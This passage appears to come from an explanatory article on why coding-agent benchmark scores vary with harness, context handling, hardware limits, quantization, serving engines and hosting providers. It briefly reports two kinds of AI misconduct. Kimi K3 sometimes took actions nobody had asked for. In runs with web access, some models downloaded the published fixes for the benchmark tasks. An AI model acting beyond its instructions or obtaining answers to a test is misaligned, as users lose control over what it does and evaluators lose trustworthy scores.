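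An agent's conversation grows with each step and can outgrow the model's context window. Claude Code and OpenCode condense it automatically, but mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so the run ends. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest tasks ended this way, although the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

Condensing the conversation helps most when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this under conditions close to home use, with models compressed to 4 bits per parameter and running on llama.cpp. The basic version of the harness sends the whole conversation every time and stops when the window is full. The managed version shortens older tool output once the prompt reaches half the window, keeps the four newest results in full, and tells the model to change its approach when it repeats a failing command. The table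 shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved with each version.

| Window in tokens | Basic version | Managed version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Managing the conversation raised the number of solved tasks by two thirds in the smallest window but made no difference in the largest. It also helped three other models at 20,480 tokens, including Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 32 solved tasks to 54. A larger window helped more than better management, so someone with spare memory should probably enlarge the window first. Lewis wrote the harness, developed it partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, and ran each task only once per version, so the gain could be smaller on other work.

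A limit on the length of a single response can also end a run. In Liu and Han's larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B hit this limit in 52 attempts with Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do that, so 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. On tasks where this had happened, a higher limit raised OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

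In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that the typical failure depended more on the harness than on the model. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. On a home computer, those extra tokens mean longer waits.

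### How much a harness changes the score

Most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that scores from single runs of the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs without changing anything, to gauge how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models without internet access, including two small Qwen models they hosted themselves. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

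The table gives the share of tasks solved on the larger task set. Where there are two figures, the second comes from a repeat run.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

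No harness was best for every model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, but on the 45 hardest tasks OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On those tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as repeating the run with the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

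Dan and colleagues also found that weaker models depended more on the harness, in their case on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, while Inkling, a weaker open-weight model, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. An exception across the two studies was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which varied less than the stronger Qwen3.8-27B.

Other comparisons report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, and cites a 15-point range for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. These are older models, and newer ones may depend less on the harness. Some large differences also come from an incomplete adapter between the harness and the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal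 adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

Harness effects appear larger outside coding, but the evidence comes from older models. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another. On two other benchmarks, harnesses written for the task beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons.

Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test differed by 27 points between harnesses. The test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and chance variation between runs was about two tasks.

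### An open-weight model in another company's harness

A developer can train a model in its own harness, so an open-weight model might do worse in a harness built for a competitor's model. This is easy to test in Claude Code, which can connect to other companies' models through a compatibility layer.

In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), a regular Claude Code user changed only the model in their setup. Kimi K3 felt slow at first, but within about an hour the user had stopped noticing the change. The session took 115 requests and cost $7.18. The user still preferred Claude Opus for difficult decisions, partly because Kimi sometimes did things nobody had asked for. Moonshot had listed this tendency among the model's limitations, along with sensitivity to the surrounding software. This is one person's impression, and the user didn't run the same work with Opus for comparison.

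Measurements also show little harm from using Claude Code. In Z.ai's own tests, quoted by SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus-2 harness and 82.7% with Claude Code, the best of the harnesses Z.ai tried. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B did about as well in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek's own harness gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash no clear advantage. The model solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks with it and 19 to 23 with the other three. Z.ai advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness, but Liu and Han calculate that one run on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

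Fine-tuned models are more of a risk. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) notes that people who fine-tune open models for coding almost always train them on records of work done in OpenHands. The resulting models score well in OpenHands and much worse in other harnesses, while the original models show no such difference. Liu and Han put the loss at up to 29 points. Anyone who gets poor results from a fine-tuned coding model should therefore check which harness its training data came from before blaming the model.

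### Memory, processors and time limits

A coding agent's score can depend on the memory and processing power of the computer where it runs its code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for the same Claude model and harness under six sets of memory and processor limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended limits strictly enforced.

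The gain came from fewer infrastructure faults and from new ways of solving tasks. Under strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure faults, such as a brief spike in memory use that shut down the agent's workspace. Tripling the recommended resources cut these faults to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, faults fell by only 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that the limits had ruled out. On one task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up all the memory under strict limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need less.

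On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points on an agent leaderboard until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which also allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output token limit because the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses.

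The benchmark's version can matter far more than any of these settings. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai reported 81.0% for GLM-5.2 on version 2.1 and 4.6% on version 3.0. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking.

### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Headline tables usually show models at high or maximum effort. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports results from Z.ai's own coding test, with every model at maximum effort. GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks and wrote about 75,000 tokens for each. Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5% with 57,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5% with 120,000. Willison's laptop produced about 20 tokens a second, so 75,000 tokens would take it about an hour. A home user who lowers the effort to get an answer in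 ten minutes is using a different configuration from the one in the table.

More reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings for four models, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting gave the same accuracy or less. For the three Claude models, the high setting was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not apply to current models, which reason for much longer. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. With so few tasks, all three changes could be due to chance.

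A token budget can penalise a model for working slowly even when it would eventually succeed. CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task, which it counts as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The total includes the conversation that the harness sends again at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, writes 1,000 tokens at each, reads 300,000 new tokens over the whole task, and sends an average of 150,000 tokens per request. Its output counts for 100,000 weighted tokens, its new reading for 69,000, and the repeated conversation for 300,000. That is 469,000 of its 500,000 weighted tokens, most of them spent on text it had already processed. A harness that condenses the conversation could let the agent take many more steps within the same budget.

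When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it reported on its Kimi website that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had reported 57.9% for Astra, so Moonshot didn't understate its competitor's score. But the benchmark has only 66 tasks, and the standard error of the difference between two models can be as much as 8 points, so Kimi's 7.5-point lead over Astra may be due to chance.

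Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* uses an index of ten tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, that the company runs itself. Kimi led Astra by two points on the index, but the other nine tests could explain why this differs from Moonshot's result. Kimi wrote 150 million output tokens during the index tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similarly priced models. It might score lower if limited to the median number of tokens.

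### Repeated attempts and the best of several runs

A tester can count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, four of them would raise one model's score from 40% to 87% and a stronger model's from 88% to almost 100%, shrinking the gap from 48 points to 13. In practice they aren't independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On SRE-Bench, Astra gained slightly less from four attempts than independence would predict. Still, a weaker model has more to gain from extra attempts, so scores for several attempts tend to make models look closer than they are. Extra attempts help a user only if there is a reliable way to tell which one worked, such as software tests.

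Reruns can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues allowed one rerun of any attempt that ran out of time or hit an infrastructure fault without passing. They applied the rule equally to every model and harness, but it helps slow combinations more than fast ones.

Reporting the best of several complete runs also raises a score. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between identical runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. A developer who tries five effort levels or five harnesses that work equally well, and reports the best, gets the same increase.

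### One harness for all models, or the best for each

Comparing models in the same harness shows the effect of changing only the model. This is more useful for someone who already works in OpenCode and wants to know what a subscription would add. Comparing each model in its best harness shows the difference between two complete setups, which is more useful for someone choosing between Claude Code with Claude and a local model in whatever tool suits it.

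Liu and Han answer both questions for one local model and one frontier model. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from a random sample of 391 of the tasks, so the gaps are approximate.

| Comparison on SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 79.3% | 14 points |
| Both in Claude Code | 95.1% | 78.2% | 17 points |
| Both in OpenCode | 93.4% | 70.1% | 23 points |
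| Each in its best harness | 95.1% | 79.3% | 16 points |

The gap is large in every row, so the harness doesn't explain most of it. The choice of tasks matters more. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus solved 36 to 38 and Qwen solved 14 to 20, a gap of about 40 percentage points. Liu and Han ran Qwen at 16 bits per parameter on a server, and SWE-bench Verified is an old public test, so the gap could be larger on a home computer with unfamiliar code.

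A common harness can also favor some models over others. Astra scored far lower in ARC Prize's shared harness than in its developer's own, and an open-weight model can likewise lose points if its developer trained it to work in a different tool. Epoch AI deals with this on Terminal-Bench by reporting a score for each combination of model and harness.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well leaderboards answer each question. Their measure of reliability runs from 0, where a ranking is pure noise, to 1, where it would repeat exactly under new conditions. On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the rankings of complete setups had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. When the researchers used the same data to rank the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. For t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of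 models is

R = V_model / (V_model + V_task/t + V_harness/h + V_rest/(t × h))

V_model is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. V_task and V_harness measure how much models' relative standing changes from task to task and from harness to harness, and V_rest is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator that contains t, but not V_harness/h. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. Learning which model is better in general requires testing in more harnesses.

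Most of these benchmarks had data from only two or three harnesses, so the estimates for models are uncertain. They also include web browsing and customer service, where harnesses differ from one another more than the coding tools Liu and Han tested. The most useful result for a home user is therefore one that matches their intended setup. Someone planning to run Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode should expect a score closer to 70% than 79% on this test, unless they can change how OpenCode handles long responses.

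## The model on the local machine: size, quantization and serving software

Qwen3.8-27B needs 54 gigabytes of memory at the 16 bits per parameter that Liu and Han used, but the largest consumer graphics cards have 32. People who run it at home use a compressed copy and different software, so their results may not match the published ones.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters take up

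bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and Qwen3.8-27B's 27 billion take up 13.5 gigabytes. Actual files are larger because low-precision formats also store a scaling factor with each small block of parameters, and people who compress models usually leave the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

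| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Published files, about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 336 GB | 404 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 59 GB | 63 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 17 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 5.2 GB |

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit storage in mind and released it in that format, so compressing it further would reduce its precision below that of the official version. Based on the file size reported by Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, it would take 49 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each just to hold the files. A deployment guide on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, suggests a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

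A model also needs working memory for its context. For each token in the conversation, the inference engine stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every attention layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This context cache takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bits / 8

In a model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, a cache that uses 16 bits per number grows by about 0.26 megabytes per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 8.6 gigabytes, and one of 262,144 tokens takes 69 gigabytes, more than the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each.

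Newer designs need less memory for the cache. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) test two models of 9 and 27 billion parameters that use full attention in only one layer out of four. The other layers keep a summary whose size doesn't grow with the conversation. With that design, the cache in the example would shrink to about 2 and 17 gigabytes. An engine can also quantize the cache to 8 bits, which would halve those sizes. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict than for parameters, because researchers have measured cache compression much less often.

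Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the computer has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives the example of a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters and reads about 40 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. A laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second can therefore produce at most about 14 tokens a second, and in practice it produced 8 to 12. On the same laptop, gpt-oss-120b produced 40 to 60 because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, though it still needs enough memory for all of them.

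### Smaller models under a famous name

People who can't run a company's largest model usually pick a smaller one from the same family. The shared name can mislead them, since a headline about Qwen3.8 may refer to the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. They can also use a distilled model, which is trained on the larger model's output.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case. In January 2025, the company released the 671-billion-parameter model along with six distilled models. These were existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on 800,000 examples R1 had helped to produce. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, lists them all under the name "deepseek-r1", which has 69 million downloads. Its standard command for R1 downloads an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model of 5.2 gigabytes. To get R1 itself, users have to add "671b" to the command and download 404 gigabytes.

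The description on that page covers both sizes of the May 2025 update and puts R1's performance close to that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small version scores well below both. In figures collected by Epoch AI, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, against 83% for o3 and 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Intelligence Index of the time, it scored 42, against 67 for o3 and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who tried "DeepSeek-R1" at home and found it disappointing may have used only the small version, not the large one that made the news.

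The model behind a label can also change. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, Willison (2025) noticed that the command for the 8-billion-parameter version had switched within a week from a Llama-based model to a Qwen-based one. Anyone who updated between two tests would have compared different models. Willison also asked the small model and the full R1 on DeepSeek's service to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The full model's drawing was much better, though this was a single attempt.

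### How far behind are models that fit on one graphics card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on GPQA Diamond, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index and a ranking based on people's votes. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level in December 2024, almost eight months earlier.

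The measured lag depends on the choice of measure as much for small models as for large ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 43% on GPQA Diamond in March 2025, a year after Claude 3 Opus had passed that level. In the voting, Gemma was less than five months behind. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its estimate.

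The 2026 evidence is less direct. According to the Hugging Face article, the best open-weight model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2024 scored 10 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, and the best one in May 2026 scored 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling the index score doesn't mean doubling the ability.

The top model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored only one point higher than Qwen3.6-27B. It needs 81 gigabytes of memory even with most of its parameters compressed to about 2 bits, while Qwen needs 15. Both scores come from uncompressed versions in data centres. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses 1 to 3 points and that DeepSeek loses slightly more because it is compressed more heavily, which could erase its lead.

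SWE-bench Verified gives a rough estimate of the lag as of August 2026. Liu and Han measured Qwen3.8-27B at 79.3% in its best harness. The top score was 79.2% in December 2025, about eight months before Qwen's release. That lag falls within Epoch's range, but it would probably be longer on a held-out test or with the model quantized to 4 bits.

### What quantization does to a model's answers

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A typical method takes a block of 32 parameters, stores one step size for the whole block, and rounds each parameter to a whole number of steps. Four bits allow only 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If the largest parameter in the block is −0.8, the step is 0.1, and a parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.20. Eight bits allow 256 whole numbers, so the step shrinks to 0.00625 and the same parameter becomes 0.231. Better methods use sample texts to choose the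 rounding that changes the model's output as little as possible.

#### The cost in benchmark points

In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) collected the public measurements they could verify for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. At 8 bits, every model scored within 0.77 points of its 16-bit original on the full MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most 4-bit versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points. The clearest losses were on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where 4-bit versions of Qwen3-14B and Mistral NeMo each lost about 4 points, more than three standard errors.

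Many of the other published differences are too small to interpret. On HumanEval, a 164-problem programming test with a standard error of about 3.9 points, quantized versions scored from 3 points below to 6 points above the original. Two publishers tested 4-bit versions of Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, and one found a loss of 1 point while the other found a gain of 4. Their scores for the uncompressed model differed by 21 points, so their test settings mattered far more than quantization did. One publisher used MMLU philosophy questions to tune the rounding of a Gemma model and then tested it on the same subject.

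In return, a 14-billion model shrinks from about 28 gigabytes to 10 and runs up to twice as fast for a single user.

#### Changed answers and background noise

A quantized model can keep its accuracy while giving different answers, because some wrong answers become right and some right ones become wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland counted these changes in two Cloudflare models built to pick one option from a fixed list. They compared each quantized version with a 16-bit version in the same engine on the same 2,400 questions, and measured accuracy on a larger set of 31,275.

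They also measured how many answers changed for reasons unrelated to quantization, including restarting the server, switching engines, processing questions in groups, and using a different routine for part of the calculation.

| Version | Changed answers, 9B | Changed answers, 27B | Accuracy change, 9B | Accuracy change, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit for llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
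| 8-bit for vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit for llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit for vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 | −0.95 | −0.65 |
| Largest change without quantization | 20 | 22 | | |

The last row comes from restarting a vLLM server with the same 4-bit model. The 8-bit version commonly used at home changed about as many answers as that restart, while the 4-bit versions changed four to seven times as many. In llama.cpp, restarting changed no answers, so the 21 and 25 changes at 8 bits are a real but small effect of quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that switching engines would change at least as many answers as 8-bit quantization, but it changed fewer.

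For the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits in llama.cpp, accuracy on the full set was practically unchanged, but 1,000 answers differed from the reference: 436 were worse, 430 were better, and 134 had changed from one wrong answer to another. The two models would look equal on a leaderboard, even though they disagree on about one question in 31. Most changes happened where the original model was unsure. On the 9-billion-parameter model, 90% of the changes at 4 bits fell on the 16% of questions where its confidence was below 0.7.

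In the study, the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits took up 16.6 gigabytes, slightly less than the 9-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and was about 1.5 points more accurate. So for a given amount of memory, a larger compressed model is probably the better choice, at least down to 4 bits. The evidence covers only one model family and one computer.

Each question in these tests requires a single choice, whereas a coding agent makes hundreds. If each decision had a 3.2% chance of changing, as with the 27-billion-parameter model, a task with 100 independent decisions would have only a 4% chance of none changing. An agent's decisions aren't independent, and a different path isn't necessarily worse. Still, Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Patodiya in which repeated runs of the same agent diverged in 37% of episodes at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. Small losses on question-answering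 tests are therefore weak evidence that losses on long tasks will also be small.

### The same weights in different engines

Inference engines do the same calculation with different code, and they also handle prompts and sampling differently. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five engines, plus Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used 16-bit precision, the same graphics chip and prompts, and always took the most likely next token. The table shows the difference in points between the highest- and lowest-scoring software for each model.

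| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Both large differences on GSM8K came from Ollama. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, and the researchers traced the loss to two hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared. This suits arithmetic poorly, because the same numbers have to be written repeatedly. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a second start-of-text marker to a prompt that already had one, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. The two gains overlap, since together they exceed the original gap.

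Smaller differences remained after the researchers matched these settings. Engines add numbers in different orders and round at different points. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and one changed token can lead to a different answer. For example, engines save time by reusing calculations for text they have already processed, and switching this off raised the distilled model's GPQA Diamond score by 3.5 points in Ollama (seven of the 198 questions) and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp (one question). No single optimization helped or hurt consistently.

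The serving engine rarely changed which model scored higher. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the models ranked in the same order as in transformers, mostly because their scores were far apart. The engine is more likely to change the order of two similar local models.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, on a consumer graphics card with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They attribute about 39% of the variation a user sees under default settings to the software itself, and the rest to random sampling and each program's defaults. The effect again depended on the model. In Ollama, Llama 3.2's scores moved by an average of 5.5 points and Gemma 3's by 1 point.

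Published scores seldom come with enough detail to adjust for model size, quantization or serving software. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 conference papers that ran open-weight models locally. Of those that released no code, only 36% named the serving engine.

### Chat templates and tool calls

If an engine gets a model's chat template wrong, the model receives a prompt in a format it wasn't trained on, and its answers get worse without any error message. Masoudian and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 through LangChain, a software wrapper, with the same weights and engine as in their reference setup. LangChain handled the prompt differently, and scores changed by an average of 4.9 points.

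Tool calls are the most fragile part because the engine has to write the list of available tools into the prompt and then find the tool request in the model's output.

#### The repair of Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results for Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as K3. Moonshot's test sends 4,000 requests and counts the valid tool calls. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. With the same weights on vLLM, it made 218. The engineer found three faults:

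1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's template would have added it on request, but vLLM passes on only the options that a template openly declares, as a security measure, and this one was hidden. The model therefore continued the user's text and often made no tool call.
2. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a small data structure. The template expected plain text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt.
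3. vLLM's parser accepted only one format for the labels on tool calls. When the model wrote a slightly different label, the parser failed and discarded a call that was otherwise correct.

Moonshot corrected the template for the first two faults. The number of valid calls then rose to 1,007 according to the post's results table, or 971 according to its text. Another 318 calls were invalid, mostly because the model tried to use tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. Moonshot's own service prevents this by blocking any token that would name an unavailable tool, but vLLM didn't have that feature. A benchmark run on vLLM before the repairs would have shown a model that could barely use tools.

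#### One request, four outcomes

In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to four engines, using small, fairly old models such as Phi-3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Engine | What it did with the request |
|---|---|
| Ollama | refused it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, and ran it for the others |
| llama.cpp | ran it for all the models tested, including the two that Ollama refused |
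| vLLM | refused it until the user switched on two options |
| SGLang | ran it, but returned the tool call as ordinary text unless the user set an option |

The refusals were easy to miss because the harness retried after Ollama's error and then saved a generic failure message as if the model had written it. An automatic analysis would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma 3 at 0%, although neither had run.

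Some of the models that did run mainly needed clearer instructions. When Tang and Zheng added a list of tools and an example format to the prompt, the share of valid calls rose from 59% to 89% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 60% to 82% for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2's share fell to 44% when they described the tools only in the prompt, without using the engine's own tool channel. These percentages are rough because there were only eight runs per model.

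Restricting the models to well-formed tool calls made all nine produce a valid call every time. But the weaker ones could no longer stop, and one kept calling tools for 869 turns.

### Short limits and missing reasoning

An engine or harness also sets the maximum length of an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same GSM8K questions, changing only this limit.

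| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

A limit of eight tokens is obviously too low, but the middle rows look like ordinary results from a mediocre model. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning, never began an answer and scored 8.4%. Current models reason for much longer. Moonshot's reference setting for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, allows 98,304 tokens per answer. Willison's 8,192-token default was also too low. A test report should include the share of answers that stop at the limit, because it shows this problem quickly.

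The context window can fail in a similar way. Ollama lists a 128,000-token window for its small R1 model, but that is the most the model supports, and the program may set aside much less to save memory. Some programs then drop the oldest messages when a conversation outgrows the window, so the model can lose the original instructions without the user noticing. The Hugging Face article also reports that long conversations slow down on recent laptops, with speed falling by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens.

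Some models also need to see their earlier reasoning when they continue a task, and a harness that keeps only the visible answers removes it. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's harness, which preserves reasoning, and this suggests that losing it could matter a lot. After complaints about strange benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot changed its service to check that users send the reasoning back.

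### Companies that host the same model

Users can avoid many of these problems by paying a company to run the model, but hosts make the same mistakes. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b by Artificial Analysis. On AIME 2025, most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Amazon's was 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's 80.0% and CompactifAI's 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so it answered every request at medium effort instead of high. Within days, Azure had fixed this and scored 93.3%.

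*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 versions of gpt-oss-120b from different hosts. Their overall quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6, and their AIME 2025 scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. The abstract gives this gap as 12.5 points, which doesn't match the paper's table. The six services that used an 8-bit format scored on average 9.0 points lower on AIME than the 13 that used a 16-bit format.

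That is a much larger loss than other studies found at 8 bits, but there are two reasons for caution. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. The scores are also about half of what most hosts reached in the test by Artificial Analysis, which suggests that Gao and colleagues used a lower reasoning effort or a tighter limit. The pattern may still be real, since small errors have more chances to affect the answer in long calculations.

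Gao and colleagues also look for undisclosed changes by sending each host 1,024 fixed prompts and comparing the probabilities it gives to each token with those of a trusted version. The 8-bit services had an average similarity of 92.1 out of 100, compared with 99.7 for the others.

Moonshot responded to the same problem by publishing a test for hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Kimi's reasoning mode needs a temperature of 1.0, and Moonshot's service now enforces this, but the company found that results from other hosts still differed widely from its own.

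The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, has six parts. The first checks that the host enforces the right settings, and a host must pass it before continuing. Two tests use images, and AIME 2025 is included to catch context cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. Another part checks tool calls, and the last is a coding benchmark that Moonshot hasn't published because it depends on the company's own test environment. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Home users can't realistically run all of it, but they can compare a few of their own results with the developer's.

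### What a user can fix

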